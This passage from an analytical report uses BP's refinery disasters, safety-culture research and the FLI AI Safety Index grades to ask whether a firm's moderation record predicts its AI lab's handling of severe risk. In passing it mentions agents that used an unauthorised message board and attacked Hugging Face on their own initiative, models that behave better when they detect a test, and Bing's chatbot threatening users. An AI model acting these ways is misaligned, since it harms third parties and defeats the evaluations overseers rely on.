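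Texas City shows that a site can have a low injury rate just before a disaster, but not that injury rates are useless for predicting one. Showing that would require comparing many refineries and finding major accidents as common among those with low rates as among the rest. Investigators study the plants that explode, so their findings leave out plants with low injury rates where nothing happens. A stronger argument against relying on injury rates is that explosions are too rare to affect the rate in a normal year, and the precautions that lower it do little to prevent explosions.

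### Five refineries with one owner

The panel examined all five of BP's American refineries, not only the one where the explosion happened. It found serious process-safety weaknesses at every one, including tolerance of serious departures from safe practice. But the refineries differed greatly in how willing people were to raise problems.

In May 2006 the panel surveyed the refineries' employees and contractors about process safety, and 7,451 of 10,298 replied. Such surveys measure what organisational researchers call safety climate. The figures below are the percentages of favourable answers from employees who worked close to the hazards.

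| What employees said of their refinery | Cherry Point | Whiting | Carson | Texas City | Toledo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It encourages people to raise process-safety concerns | 95 | 87 | 86 | 72 | 67 |
| Workers bother to report minor process incidents | 77 | 62 | 54 | 47 | 56 |
| Short-term financial goals do not compromise process safety | 83 | 69 | 80 | 56 | 54 |

The survey took place more than a year after the explosion, which may have made the answers at Texas City more or less favorable. Nobody had used the same questions elsewhere, so the results cannot show whether BP was worse than its competitors. They can be used to compare the five sites with each other, and the panel formed a similar impression from interviews and visits.

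In *Statement from Carolyn W. Merritt, Chairman and CEO, U.S. Chemical Safety Board*, her response to the panel's report, Merritt said that "safety culture is created at the top". The survey only partly supports this. BP's leaders chose what every refinery measured and rewarded, which helps explain the weaknesses that all five shared. But Cherry Point and Carson had developed their better habits under an earlier owner, ARCO. Many people at Carson credited a plant manager who had responded firmly to three serious accidents in 1998. Staff at Cherry Point were sometimes openly hostile to safety programmes from headquarters. An outsider who knew only BP's overall record would have misjudged both sites, and could misjudge an AI lab bought by a large firm in the same way.

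Even Cherry Point's record was less reliable than it looked. In almost every year from 2000 to 2006, the refinery reported no overdue equipment inspections. When the panel's engineers visited, they found that several pressure vessels and many sections of piping were overdue for inspection.

### The same failures at other sites

BP had been warned before Texas City about relying on injury rates. In 2000 its complex at Grangemouth, Scotland, had a large fire and two other serious incidents within a short period. The British safety regulator concluded that BP had drawn false reassurance from its figures for injuries that kept people off work. In 2004 three BP engineers, including the process safety manager at Texas City, published an article with the same lesson. But investigators who later asked BP's managers about Grangemouth found that several, including senior executives, knew little about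 its lessons.

Baker and colleagues called the similarities between Grangemouth and Texas City "striking". At both sites they saw weak leadership on process safety, poor measurement, too much focus on personal injuries and a failure to finish corrective work. Texas City had two more serious incidents within five months of the explosion, both caused by equipment failures. The first, a hydrogen fire in July 2005, caused $30 million of damage, according to Merritt.

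BP responded, and by 2006 a committee of its board was tracking six measures of process safety, including overdue inspections and accidental releases. In March 2007 the U.S. Chemical Safety Board urged the company to appoint a director with expertise in process safety. BP's worst accident came three years later, in a different part of the business.

### Deepwater Horizon, April 2010

On 20 April 2010, gas surged up a well that BP was drilling in the Gulf of Mexico and exploded on the Deepwater Horizon, a floating rig, killing eleven people. The rig sank two days later, and oil flowed into the sea for 87 days. The rig had gone seven years without a lost-time injury, one serious enough to keep someone off work. Managers from BP and the rig's owner were on board that day, partly to congratulate the crew on this record.

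Transocean, a drilling contractor, owned the rig and employed most of the crew, including nine of the people who died. The good injury record was therefore mainly Transocean's, while BP had designed the well and made many of the important decisions about it. This makes the accident weaker evidence about BP's own injury figures than Texas City is, but it is still a second case, at a different company, where a good injury record was a poor guide to the risk of a major accident.

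In January 2011, a national commission appointed by President Obama found that the cement at the bottom of the well had failed to hold back the gas, and that BP and Transocean staff had misread a pressure test that should have revealed the problem. The crew then missed signs that gas was entering the well. The commission traced most of these mistakes to poor management at BP, Transocean and Halliburton, which had supplied the cement. In 2014 a federal judge assigned 67% of the fault to BP, 30% to Transocean and 3% to Halliburton.

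Transocean continued to rely on injury statistics after the explosion. In 2011 it told its shareholders that 2010 had been the best year for safety in its history, as measured by its incident rates.

### What BP's record did predict

BP's low injury rates did not predict the accidents at Texas City in 2005 or on the Deepwater Horizon in 2010. Its history of poor process safety would have been a better predictor, because the same weaknesses appeared in Scotland in 2000, at Texas City and, at least in part, on the Deepwater Horizon. A safety record may therefore be informative about one kind of risk but misleading about another.

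The evidence for this is only suggestive. BP is a huge company in a dangerous industry, so several major accidents in ten years could partly be bad luck. Investigators who know about an earlier accident may also be quick to see the same causes in the next one. Baker and colleagues warned that past process accidents are of limited use for predicting new ones, because such accidents are rare and often have unrelated causes.

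They recommended watching for smaller signs of trouble, such as leaks and overdue tests. Toledo may show what these signs can reveal. In 2005 it had 99 accidental releases, more than five times as many as Carson, the next highest of the four refineries other than Texas City. Toledo also had the worst answers to two of the three survey questions above. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Investigation Digest* (2025) connects Texas City with a 2022 fire at Toledo that killed two workers. But sixteen years is a long gap, and one fire at one refinery is weak evidence.

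Even measures of process safety can move in opposite directions. At Texas City, accidental releases rose by 52% between 2002 and 2004, while the number of overdue inspections fell by 15%. Someone tracking only the inspections would have thought that process safety was improving.

### Heinrich's triangle

The belief that small accidents indicate the risk of large ones is much older than BP's mistake. In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, estimated that for every major injury there were 29 minor ones and 300 accidents that hurt nobody. People usually draw these numbers as a triangle with the major injury at the top. Many safety managers concluded that all three levels had the same causes, so a company could prevent disasters by reducing minor accidents.

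Heinrich also blamed 88% of accidents on unsafe acts by workers. In 2001, managers at Texas City similarly attributed 90% of the refinery's injuries to unsafe acts and called for more workers to join its behaviour observation programme. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, that programme did not typically examine process safety.

There are good reasons to doubt the triangle. Heinrich's original records are lost, so nobody can check the ratio. If minor and fatal accidents always had the same causes, their rates should fall together. But in the United States, reported injuries have fallen much faster than deaths at work since the early 1990s, though this may be partly because companies report a smaller share of minor injuries than they used to. Texas City is a clearer counterexample, because preventing falls would not have repaired the tower's gauge.

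A narrower version of Heinrich's triangle fits Texas City fairly well. Later editions of his book specified that the 330 accidents were of the same kind. At Texas City, most earlier restarts had left too much liquid in the tower, and flammable material had already escaped from the stack eight times without killing anyone. If BP had properly investigated these smaller failures of the same equipment, they would have provided useful warnings about the tower that injuries such as falls from ladders could not.

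### From refineries to AI models

Content moderation differs from managing severe model risk in much the same way that personal safety differs from process safety. A platform can count harmful posts and reward managers for reducing them, as BP did with injuries. But a model might help someone make a biological weapon only once, so a lab may not be able to track that risk by counting incidents.

By analogy with BP's leaks, the most useful warnings of a severe failure would be smaller failures of the same kind. OpenAI had such warnings in the weeks before the attack on Hugging Face but let the test continue. How a lab responds to these warnings is probably better evidence about its next serious incident than anything in a moderation record.

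The comparison is weaker when it comes to knowing what to check, because a refinery's hazards were well understood. Engineers knew what would happen if flammable liquid escaped near a running engine, and they could list every relief valve and the date of its last test. BP mostly failed to act on dangers that someone in the company had already identified. An AI lab may not know that a model has a dangerous ability until someone thinks to test for it, and there is no agreed list of what to test.

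Tests of AI models are also less dependable than inspections of refinery equipment, because a model that detects a test may behave better during it, while a relief valve works the same way whether or not an inspector is present. A lab with no overdue tests could therefore still miss the danger. Good results also go out of date much sooner, because labs replace their models every few months, while much of the equipment at Texas City had been there for decades.

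BP's case is also limited to good records, since neither Texas City nor the Deepwater Horizon had a high injury rate. It shows that a good record on small harms is a poor reason to trust a company with large ones, but it isn't evidence that a bad record is meaningless. Google's handling of severe risk therefore shouldn't be trusted just because harmful videos were once becoming rarer on YouTube. The case is much less useful for judging how worried to be about xAI, whose sister platform has a poor moderation record.

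## Research on how safety habits persist and spread within firms

BP's five refineries had very different safety habits despite sharing an owner, and at Texas City leaks became more common while the injury rate looked better than ever. One company's history can't show how typical either pattern is. Organisational researchers have compared larger numbers of workplaces, so they can estimate how closely one safety record follows another. They mostly studied factories, hospitals and start-ups, so their results apply to platforms and AI labs only by analogy.

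### What a correlation of 0.3 is worth

Many of these results are correlations. Two traits with a correlation of 1 rise and fall together perfectly, while a correlation of 0 means that one is no help in guessing the other, at least along a straight line. Suppose that good moderation and good handling of model risk correlate at 0.3 across firms. That number is an assumption, though several of the measured links below are of similar size. If both traits follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, then the chance that a firm above the median on moderation is also above the median on model risk is

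0.5 + arcsin(0.3) ÷ π ≈ 0.5 + 0.305 ÷ 3.142 ≈ 0.60

Using a firm's moderation record to predict whether it is in the better or worse half on model risk would give the right answer for six firms in ten, compared with five for random guessing. Of every ten firms with better-than-average moderation, four would still be in the worse half.

An extreme record is more informative. Under the same assumptions, a firm that moderates worse than 95% of others has about a 70% chance of being in the worse half on model risk.

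### Founding conditions

In 1965 the sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe observed that organisations founded in the same period tend to resemble each other, and that the resemblance can last for generations. Founders build with the technology, workers and ideas available at the time, and later managers inherit routines and investments that are hard to replace. Researchers call this imprinting. In a 2013 review, Christopher Marquis and András Tilcsik described it as a short sensitive period in which an organisation takes on features of its surroundings, then keeps them after the surroundings change. They argued that such periods can also occur during upheavals after the founding. If so, Twitter's sale in 2022 may have set new habits, and the company's earlier record would be a poor guide to how it behaves now.

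A ten-year study of more than 150 Silicon Valley start-ups found that firms that changed the founder's model of employee relations were three times more likely to fail than firms that kept it (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2007). It also found that changing the model did more damage than replacing the founding chief executive with an outsider. The comparison probably exaggerates the effect, because a firm already in trouble has more reason to change how it treats its staff. But if firms that change do fail more often, the older firms that survive will mostly be ones that kept their founding habits.

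New firms can also inherit habits from the firms their founders came from. *Imprinting through inheritance* traces several family trees of companies and measures their entrepreneurial proclivity, or readiness to start new ventures. Conditions in the founding era strongly influenced the first generation of firms but had no influence on later generations, which resembled the generation before them. Readiness to start ventures is very different from safety, but if safety habits pass down in the same way, an outsider should learn more about Anthropic from the early practices of OpenAI, where its founders worked, than from any platform's record. Imprinting gives little reason to expect DeepMind or xAI to have inherited a platform's habits, because neither lab grew out of YouTube or X. It gives more reason to expect this of Meta's earlier AI teams, which developed inside the company.

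Edgar Schein, a psychologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, explained how habits survive after the people who started them have left. He divided an organisation's culture into what a visitor can see, what the organisation says it values, and the assumptions that staff no longer think to question. New employees learn those assumptions by watching what leaders pay attention to, whom they reward and how they react in a crisis. Schein drew largely on companies he had advised, and his account does not measure how strong these effects are. It suggests that delaying a valuable product because of a danger, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra, is better evidence of what a lab's leaders assume than a safety framework, which is a statement of values that any lab can write.

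### How well past injuries predict later ones

Workplace injuries give a more direct measure of persistence. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) used to collect injury figures from tens of thousands of workplaces each year and list the worst for inspection. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2017), in *Organizational and Geographic Spillover Effects of Regulatory Inspections*, report that among workplaces that had ever been on the list, one year's rate of fairly serious injuries had a correlation of 0.55 with the next year's. By the formula above, a site in the worse half one year would have about a 69% chance of being there again the next. This is approximate, because injury rates don't follow a bell curve.

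A correlation of 0.55 is high for this research, but the conditions were unusually favourable because the researchers compared the same site on the same measure only a year apart. Predicting a lab's conduct from a moderation record means comparing different parts of the firm and different kinds of harm, often several years apart, and each of these differences should weaken the correlation. However, the sample contained only sites that had reported high injury rates at some point, so the correlation across all workplaces could be higher.

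OSHA sometimes lacked the staff to inspect every site on its list, so its software chose some at random, which let researchers measure the effect of an inspection. In *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023) found that each inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over five years, a fall of 9%. Using machine learning, they estimated that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by inspecting the sites where an inspection would prevent the most. It could have prevented nearly as many by inspecting the sites with the highest predicted injuries.

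The same researchers point out in The Regulatory Review's *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* that a workplace with a bad record is not necessarily among the most dangerous today. OSHA's list for a given year used injury rates from two years earlier. A moderation record can also go out of date, since the rules and staff behind it may have changed. YouTube reported falling prevalence figures up to 2020, for example, but it has since loosened several of its rules.

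### Differences between groups in one firm

Even an up-to-date record for a whole firm may be a poor guide to one part of it. Safety climate is employees' shared perception of how much safety matters at their workplace relative to competing goals such as speed. They judge this mainly by what managers do. If a supervisor tells them to skip a precaution whenever production falls behind, they conclude that speed comes first, regardless of the company's stated priorities.

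In *A Multilevel Model of Safety Climate*, Zohar and Luria (2005) measured safety climate in 36 small and medium-sized factories. They asked 3,952 production workers in 401 groups one set of questions about top management and another about their direct supervisor. Over the next three months, observers visited each group at seven random times and recorded how often people worked safely. A safety inspector separately checked each factory for hazards such as fire, noise and toxic substances.

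| What Zohar and Luria compared | Correlation | Chance of being above the median on one if above it on the other |
|---|---|---|
| Climate in the company and climate in the group | 0.41 | 63% |
| Climate in the company and the group's observed behaviour | 0.20 | 56% |
| Climate in the group and the group's observed behaviour | 0.38 | 62% |
| Climate in the company and the inspector's score for hazards | 0.46 | 65% |
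| The inspector's score for hazards and the group's observed behaviour | 0.25 | 58% |

The percentages here come from applying the same formula to the published correlations. On average, groups worked safely 66% of the time. A group with a safety climate one standard deviation better than average worked safely about five percentage points more often. The same improvement in the company's climate went with a gain of less than three points, which disappeared once Zohar and Luria controlled for the group's own climate. Top management seemed to affect behaviour only through supervisors.

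If AI companies work the same way, an outsider should put more weight on who runs the lab day to day than on the whole firm's reputation. The distinction matters less where the owner is also a hands-on manager, as Musk is at xAI.

A group's safety climate also followed the company's more closely when its tasks were repetitive and covered by detailed procedures. Supervisors of less predictable work had more freedom to set their own priorities. Research on new AI models is much less routine than factory production, so a lab's habits may depend heavily on its own managers. However, the effect was small in these factories, and AI research may differ from factory maintenance in many other ways.

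Zohar and Luria also report that when a group's safety climate differed greatly from its company's, the group's was better in 84% of cases. They suggest that top managers tolerate supervisors who are stricter about safety, as long as this doesn't cost too much. That would make a careful lab inside a careless firm more likely than the reverse. But workers' average rating was lower for their supervisors (3.37 out of 5) than for top management (3.69), which is hard to reconcile with the 84% figure unless the researchers adjusted the scores before comparing them.

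### Injuries also shape the climate

Workplaces with a good safety climate tend to have fewer injuries, but the cause can run in either direction. In 2009 Michael Christian and colleagues pooled earlier research on workplace safety and found that, of the personal and workplace factors they examined, the climate in a worker's group had the strongest link with accidents and injuries. A year later Jeremy Beus and colleagues separated studies that measured climate before counting injuries from those that counted injuries first. They found that past injuries predicted an organisation's climate better than its climate predicted later injuries. Climate also predicted injuries less well when researchers counted them over a longer period.

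The reverse effect may arise because workers who see a colleague badly hurt decide that management doesn't care about safety, while workers at a plant that has been lucky decide that it does. Luck would matter even more for severe model risk, because most labs will go years without a catastrophe however they behave. Staff could sincerely describe a lab as safe because nothing terrible has happened there yet.

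Outsiders also risk counting one event twice, because former employees may describe a company's culture more harshly after a public failure than they would have a month earlier. Former xAI employees, for instance, criticized the company in early 2026, soon after the scandal over Grok's images. Their criticism may be accurate, but it is not fully independent of the scandal. Warnings that staff wrote before a failure, such as those in Meta's internal emails about chatbots, don't have this problem.

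### What moves between units

In 2000, Linda Argote and Paul Ingram described how one part of a firm can learn from another. They argued that an organisation's knowledge is held in its people, tools and tasks, and in the connections among these, such as who uses which tool for which job. People can adapt what they know to a new setting, while tools are easier to copy but may not suit the new work. The connections are the hardest to move, because a team's way of working depends on colleagues and equipment that the receiving unit may not have.

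In an earlier study, Eric Darr, Argote and Dennis Epple followed 36 pizza shops belonging to ten franchise owners. As a shop gained experience, costs also fell at its owner's other shops, but not at shops of the same brand with different owners. However, making pizza is much the same job in every shop, while a moderator who moves to an AI lab has to learn a different one.

The best evidence that safety itself spreads within firms comes from OSHA's random inspections. Johnson and colleagues studied uninspected sites that had the same owner as an inspected one. Because OSHA chose many of the inspected sites at random, a shared culture or local economy was unlikely to explain a difference between these uninspected sites and comparable ones.

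One extra inspection reduced the rate of injuries that kept people off work by 2.2% at the firm's other sites over the following four years. The reduction was 7.7% at sister sites in the same OSHA region (the country has ten), close to the 9% that the researchers later found at inspected sites. They detected no effect on neighbouring workplaces with different owners.

Safety improvements can therefore spread within a firm, but the average effect was small and depended heavily on distance. The researchers had expected a larger effect at sister sites doing the same kind of work, but their results did not support this, so industry apparently did not matter much. This mildly supports the expectation that a platform and a lab will influence each other despite their different work.

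A less encouraging explanation is that managers may have fixed the firm's other sites because they expected inspectors there next, without any change in the firm's culture. OSHA could treat a violation as a repeat offence if another site of the same firm had broken the same rule in the previous three years. For part of the period, a very serious violation at one site also gave the firm's other sites higher priority for inspection. A platform and a lab are in a similar position only where one regulator covers both, as the European Commission partly does for X and Grok.

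A tool that worked well in one setting can do harm in another if nobody checks that it suits the new one. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) describes how Boeing defended a new subsystem in its 737 MAX-8 airliner by telling regulators that it had worked well in a military tanker. The airliner's version had important differences that Boeing did not explain to pilots. Fatal accidents followed, and the fleet was grounded for more than a year. Dobbe (2022) argues more generally in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* that safety depends on how technology, people and institutions work together, so a system can be unsafe even when its parts are reliable.

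For *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer interviewed 26 people who worked on AI ethics at eight companies. At some of these companies, ethics staff had built classifiers and lists of blocked words that any product team could use. Sharing tools this way might let moderation experience reach an AI lab. But when one company rushed out a company-wide blocklist before public demonstrations of new products, the list broke other systems.

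### From one kind of conduct to another

A platform's moderators and a lab's safety testers do different work in different places. Even within one factory, Zohar and Luria found only a modest link between two kinds of safety. The inspector's score for physical hazards, which depend mostly on top management's decisions, had a correlation of 0.25 with how safely people worked. These two kinds of safety resemble BP's division between dangerous equipment and everyday behaviour, and the modest link between them suggests that the gap at Texas City was an extreme case of a common pattern.

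Hospitals offer a closer parallel to the question of whether a firm's trust and safety record predicts how its AI lab will handle model risk. In 2005 Ashish Jha and colleagues examined how often more than 3,500 American hospitals gave patients the recommended treatment for heart attacks, heart failure and pneumonia. Hospitals that did well on heart attacks usually did well on heart failure too, but their performance on heart attacks predicted whether they would treat pneumonia well barely better than chance.

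Heart attacks and heart failure involve many of the same specialists, drugs and routines, while other staff often treat pneumonia. Similarly, removing abusive images from a platform is fairly close to stopping a chatbot from making them, while testing a model for help with biological weapons is a more distant task. But a firm may not handle even similar tasks equally well. Meta's chatbot rules were lax about children, although its platform rules were supposed to protect them.

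Misconduct may also spread because the same pressure produces several kinds of it. In a 2021 paper, Aneesh Raghunandan compared American firms' financial misconduct with wage theft, which is paying workers less than the law requires. Wage theft was more common at firms that had barely met their earnings targets. This suggests a common cause, since underpaying staff and manipulating accounts can both help a firm reach a target. Commercial pressure could likewise weaken both moderation and model testing.

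Raghunandan also found that firms caught stealing wages became more likely to commit financial misconduct. They were still under pressure to meet targets, and wage theft had become a riskier way to do it. If this is common, then when a regulator forces a platform to improve, that might be a reason to look harder at conduct the regulator can't see. No one has shown that this happens with AI labs, and poor model testing may only be neglect, whereas accounting fraud is deliberate.

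The Regulatory Review's *Updating OSHA Inspection Policies* (2013) explains that choosing inspection sites by injury rate alone led inspectors to many firms that were obeying the rules and missed dangerous firms, some of which had under-reported their injuries. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania expected financial turmoil and violations of other regulations to be better warning signs. This was a hypothesis they planned to test, so it shouldn't count as evidence that rule-breaking in one area predicts danger in another.

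### Forgetting and layoffs

A firm can also lose good habits. In 2000 the economist Lanier Benkard studied how many hours of labour Lockheed needed to build each L-1011 airliner. The hours fell at first as workers gained experience, but rose after the company cut production. Benkard estimated that Lockheed's stock of experience shrank by about 39% a year unless new production replaced it. At that rate, a firm that stopped a kind of work would have about 23% of its experience left after three years.

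Moderation experience may not fade at the same speed as experience building aircraft. Written policies and trained classifiers remain after staff leave, whereas aircraft workers take much of their skill with them. But classifiers lose value unless engineers update them. If anything like Benkard's rate applies, what a company did well five years ago will be weak evidence of what its staff can do today.

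Some of the people Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed had seen this happen. When they tried to list their companies' AI models, they sometimes found incomplete documentation, or models that nobody fully understood because the original developers had left. One company had laid off a senior ethics employee and informally asked someone else to continue part of the work as a volunteer.

Reorganisations can have a similar effect without anyone leaving the company. In *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) cite earlier research which found that reshuffling teams disrupts their memory of past decisions and the relationships they rely on. For their own study, they interviewed 17 people in China working in or close to red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find out how it might cause harm. More than half had been doing this work for less than a year. A new field has many beginners,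 but a team whose members mostly arrived within the past year has few people who remember why it adopted a rule.

Layoffs may also change how the remaining staff behave. In a 2002 laboratory experiment, Tahira Probst threatened some student volunteers with dismissal from a simulated job. They produced more than the others but did lower-quality work and broke more safety rules. The students faced the threat only briefly and had little to lose, so the experiment can't show how long the effect lasts in a real company. It does suggest that Twitter's cuts, or similar cuts at a lab, could do damage beyond the loss of the work done by the people who left. Staff who fear for their jobs may hesitate to slow down a release.

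### Policies that change little

Outsiders often judge a firm by its rules, which gives firms a reason to adopt rules they don't intend to follow closely. In 1977 the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations set up offices and procedures partly because regulators, investors and the public expect them. Because following every procedure would interfere with daily work, they argued, managers keep the procedures separate from the work. Meyer and Rowan called this separation decoupling.

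Ren and colleagues distinguish two forms of decoupling. In policy–practice decoupling, a company adopts a rule but doesn't carry it out, as when a lab promises to test every model and then releases one untested. Outsiders can catch this by comparing the lab's promises with its releases. In means–ends decoupling, staff follow the rule faithfully but it fails to achieve its purpose. For example, if a lab runs every test it promised on a model that recognises tests and behaves better during them, the results may be worthless. To catch this, outsiders need to know whether the tests work.

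Kroll and colleagues think much of what AI companies do about risk is of the second kind. They describe model-focused audits and documentation as rituals whose value nobody has established. They recommend looking at the whole organisation instead, including whether it is always in a rush, whether safety staff have senior positions and whether it rewards habitual critics. If they are right, the model cards and frameworks that make xAI, Meta and Google look more careful are weaker evidence than they appear.

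The examples Kroll and colleagues give support part of this argument. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, some engineers knew that a rubber seal could fail, but NASA had grown used to accepting such problems. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. OpenAI's staff were similarly slow to act when they saw agents using an unauthorised message board. But Kroll and colleagues also dismiss worries about disasters caused by AI itself as a distraction, and the attack on Hugging Face counts against that view. Poor management let the attack continue, but the agents started it on their own initiative, so it was also important to know what the models could do and were inclined to do.

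### Inside the AI ethics teams

Interviews by Ahlawat and colleagues show how decoupling happens inside technology companies. The researchers spoke to engineers, product managers and other staff between February and July 2023, when companies were rushing to add generative AI to their products. The interviewees' employers had between a few hundred and 300,000 employees.

Ethics staff could usually measure a problem but had much less say over whether anyone fixed it. Measuring a problem places little burden on a product team, but fixing it may delay a launch or remove a feature that customers want. One scientist began working on an important product three months before its release and was told, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think." The company had well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures, so an outsider who read only the procedures would have overestimated the scientist's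 influence.

In one case, an ethics team wanted to restrict certain sensitive requests to a generative AI product because people might misuse them. The product team refused because it considered the feature an important selling point, but it accepted stricter limits elsewhere in the product as a compromise. Interviewees also said that staff had already known about some of the faults that made the news after a launch.

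They had more success arguing that a change would improve the product, prevent a public scandal or meet a legal requirement than appealing to ethics alone. The legal argument was the strongest, and one interviewee said that a single lawyer's objection could overrule any number of unhappy executives. A product manager said that if a fairness problem carried no legal risk and fixing it would clearly hurt the product, there was "virtually no way" to get the work done.

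This is another reason to look at incentives before reputation. It also suggests that an ethics team could have far more influence after a new law or a scandal, even if its members and their beliefs stay the same. Some of that influence can last. During a high-risk period, one engineer developed a way to distinguish between kinds of sensitive content, and it later grew into a wider project.

The study has two important limits. The researchers did not interview people who worked only on the product side, and ethics staff may blame product teams for decisions that were made for good reasons. The researchers also recruited partly through personal contacts and earlier interviewees, which can bring in people with similar complaints.

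Half of the interviewees worked at three social media companies and half at five companies that sell mainly to businesses. Comparing the two groups might have shown whether experience with a platform changes how a company treats AI risks. But the researchers did not publish who worked where, to protect the interviewees' identities, so readers can't compare the groups.

Ahlawat and colleagues called the relationship between trust and safety and AI ethics "underexamined". They found that the two groups often had overlapping responsibilities and did similar work, but came from different cultures. The study may overstate the overlap, because it included trust and safety staff only if their jobs centred on AI ethics. It excluded staff who moderate posts and whose jobs don't involve AI, although their work makes up most of a moderation record.

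A larger study would not have enough firms. Researchers would need about 85 firms with both a moderation record and a model-risk record to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3 at the usual significance level. Among the companies compared here, only Meta, Google, Microsoft and Musk's group have both.

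## The firms compared: how much a moderation record tells

Four firms are too few for a statistical study, but an outsider can compare them. The table below also includes OpenAI and Anthropic, which have no long platform history. The entries on lawsuits against Google and OpenAI come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which also grades AI labs.

| Firm | Moderation record | Product harm | Severe-risk practice | Shared leadership | Separation of platform and lab |
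|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X and xAI | Much weaker since 2022 | About 3 million sexualised images in eleven days | Tiny safety team, late first model card, fuller reports since | Musk runs both | Low since the 2025 merger |
| Meta | Looser since January 2025 | Chatbot rules allowed romantic talk with children | Detailed tests and added safeguards in 2026 | Zuckerberg controls both | Partial: a new division, but its model runs Meta AI |
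| Google | Looser since 2023 | Lawsuits over chatbots and self-harm | Staged framework, long reports, one late model card | Separate heads, one parent company | Fairly high: DeepMind began as an independent company |
| Microsoft | No comparable figures for LinkedIn | Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023 | Published framework, few leading models of its own | Separate heads, one chief executive | High |
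| OpenAI | None of any length | Lawsuits over chatbots and suicide | Broad outside testing, but missed warnings before the Hugging Face attack | – | – |
| Anthropic | None | Few widely reported cases | First framework, later dropped its promise to pause | – | – |

X, Meta and Google have all loosened their moderation, so loosening alone cannot explain why their labs handle severe risk so differently, though how far each firm went might. The differences fit somewhat better with whether the platform and the lab share a leader. Severe-risk practice is weakest at xAI, where one man runs both the platform and the lab, and strongest at DeepMind, which has its own head and began as a separate company. But DeepMind also has more money than xAI and a much longer interest in severe risk, and three cases are too few to separate these explanations.

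### How reviewers grade the labs

The Future of Life Institute publishes its index about twice a year. For the summer 2026 edition, its staff gathered evidence up to 3 June on 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds people), governance, and information sharing. They used company documents, safety benchmarks, news reports and a survey that five of the nine companies answered.

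Seven reviewers then gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew best, deciding for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. Most are academics who work on AI safety or governance, such as Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. The Institute converted the grades to points, from 4 for an A to 0 for an F, and averaged them within each domain and then across the six domains. The previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), had eight reviewers grade eight companies on 35 indicators.

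| Lab | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | −0.01 |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | −0.03 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | −0.07 |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | +0.22 |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | −0.24 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 | −0.11 |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | −0.52 |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | −0.55 |
| Mistral | not graded | 0.33 | |

Meta was the only company whose score rose. xAI fell from fourth place to seventh and received a failing grade. This seems to be weak evidence for judging xAI by X's record, because DeepSeek, a Chinese lab with no large platform behind it, fell slightly further and also failed. So did Mistral, a French lab that also has no large platform.

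Labs without a large social platform took the top two places and the bottom two. The three labs with one (Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI) averaged 1.33 in summer 2026, and five without one (Anthropic, OpenAI, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Mistral) averaged 1.32. Alibaba is harder to classify because it is best known for its shopping sites, but adding it to either group changes that group's average by only about a tenth of a point. With so few labs, the close match is partly luck, and the comparison covers only whether a firm has a platform, not how well it moderates one. Still, it doesn't support the idea that running a platform makes a lab better or worse.

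### Meta's two grades

Meta's grades differ widely between domains, which its overall score doesn't show. In summer 2026 reviewers gave it a D− for current harms and a C− for safety frameworks, a gap of one full point. Seven months earlier it had a D+ in both. Reviewers praised its new framework's description of how a catastrophe might happen, while one called the company "notorious for kids' safety issues, leading to a $375 million jury finding". The C− is still modest, since a C in the grading guide means a basic framework without clear thresholds or detail on governance.

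The domains closest to severe risk are risk assessment, safety frameworks and existential safety. In winter 2025 Meta and xAI both received D, D+ and F in these domains, respectively, even though X's moderation record was already much worse than Meta's. By the summer Meta was ahead in two of the three, although its moderation had not obviously improved.

### What else affects the grades

The overall score is a poor measure of how a firm handles severe risks, because one of its six parts covers current harms. xAI's F in that part rests partly on images that Grok posted on X, and Meta's reputation on children's safety comes largely from Facebook and Instagram. Comparing the overall score with a moderation record therefore partly compares that record with itself. Averaging only the letter grades in the three severe-risk domains gives about 1.8 for Google DeepMind, 1.0 for Meta and 0.6 for xAI,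 so the three firms stay in the same order.

Some grades may have changed between editions for reasons other than the firms' conduct. The Institute added two indicators to the current-harms domain, one on serious incidents and one on military use, so Meta's lower grade there may partly reflect these additions. Two reviewers also left and one joined. The Institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't check whether the new reviewer was stricter.

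The survey probably affected the grades too. xAI answered it in 2025 but not in 2026, and Meta did the reverse. Answering counts as an indicator, and the answers supply much of the evidence on outside testing and whistleblowing. Meta's grade for information sharing rose from D− to D+, while xAI's fell from C to D. Refusing to answer is a slightly bad sign about a lab's openness, but it isn't evidence that the lab tests its models less.

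xAI's grade may also be too low because some of the evidence was old. The reviewers' grading sheets covered Grok 4.1 and xAI's framework of August 2025. By June 2026 xAI had published a newer framework and a fuller report on Grok 4.20, a model that outside evaluators had tested.

Reviewers also knew which company they were grading. A reviewer who remembers what happened at Twitter may read a vague passage in an xAI document less charitably than the same passage from Google. That would make moderation records and lab grades correlate even if no habits had carried over.

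The Future of Life Institute campaigns for stricter control of AI, and it chose both the reviewers and the indicators. One indicator gives credit for endorsing a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe, a cause the Institute promotes. David Krueger, one of the reviewers, calls the companies' lack of progress towards credible safety plans "scandalous" on the Institute's website. Such strong views probably lower everyone's grades more than they change the ranking, but they may still favour labs whose leaders talk openly about catastrophe.

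### The promises to the White House

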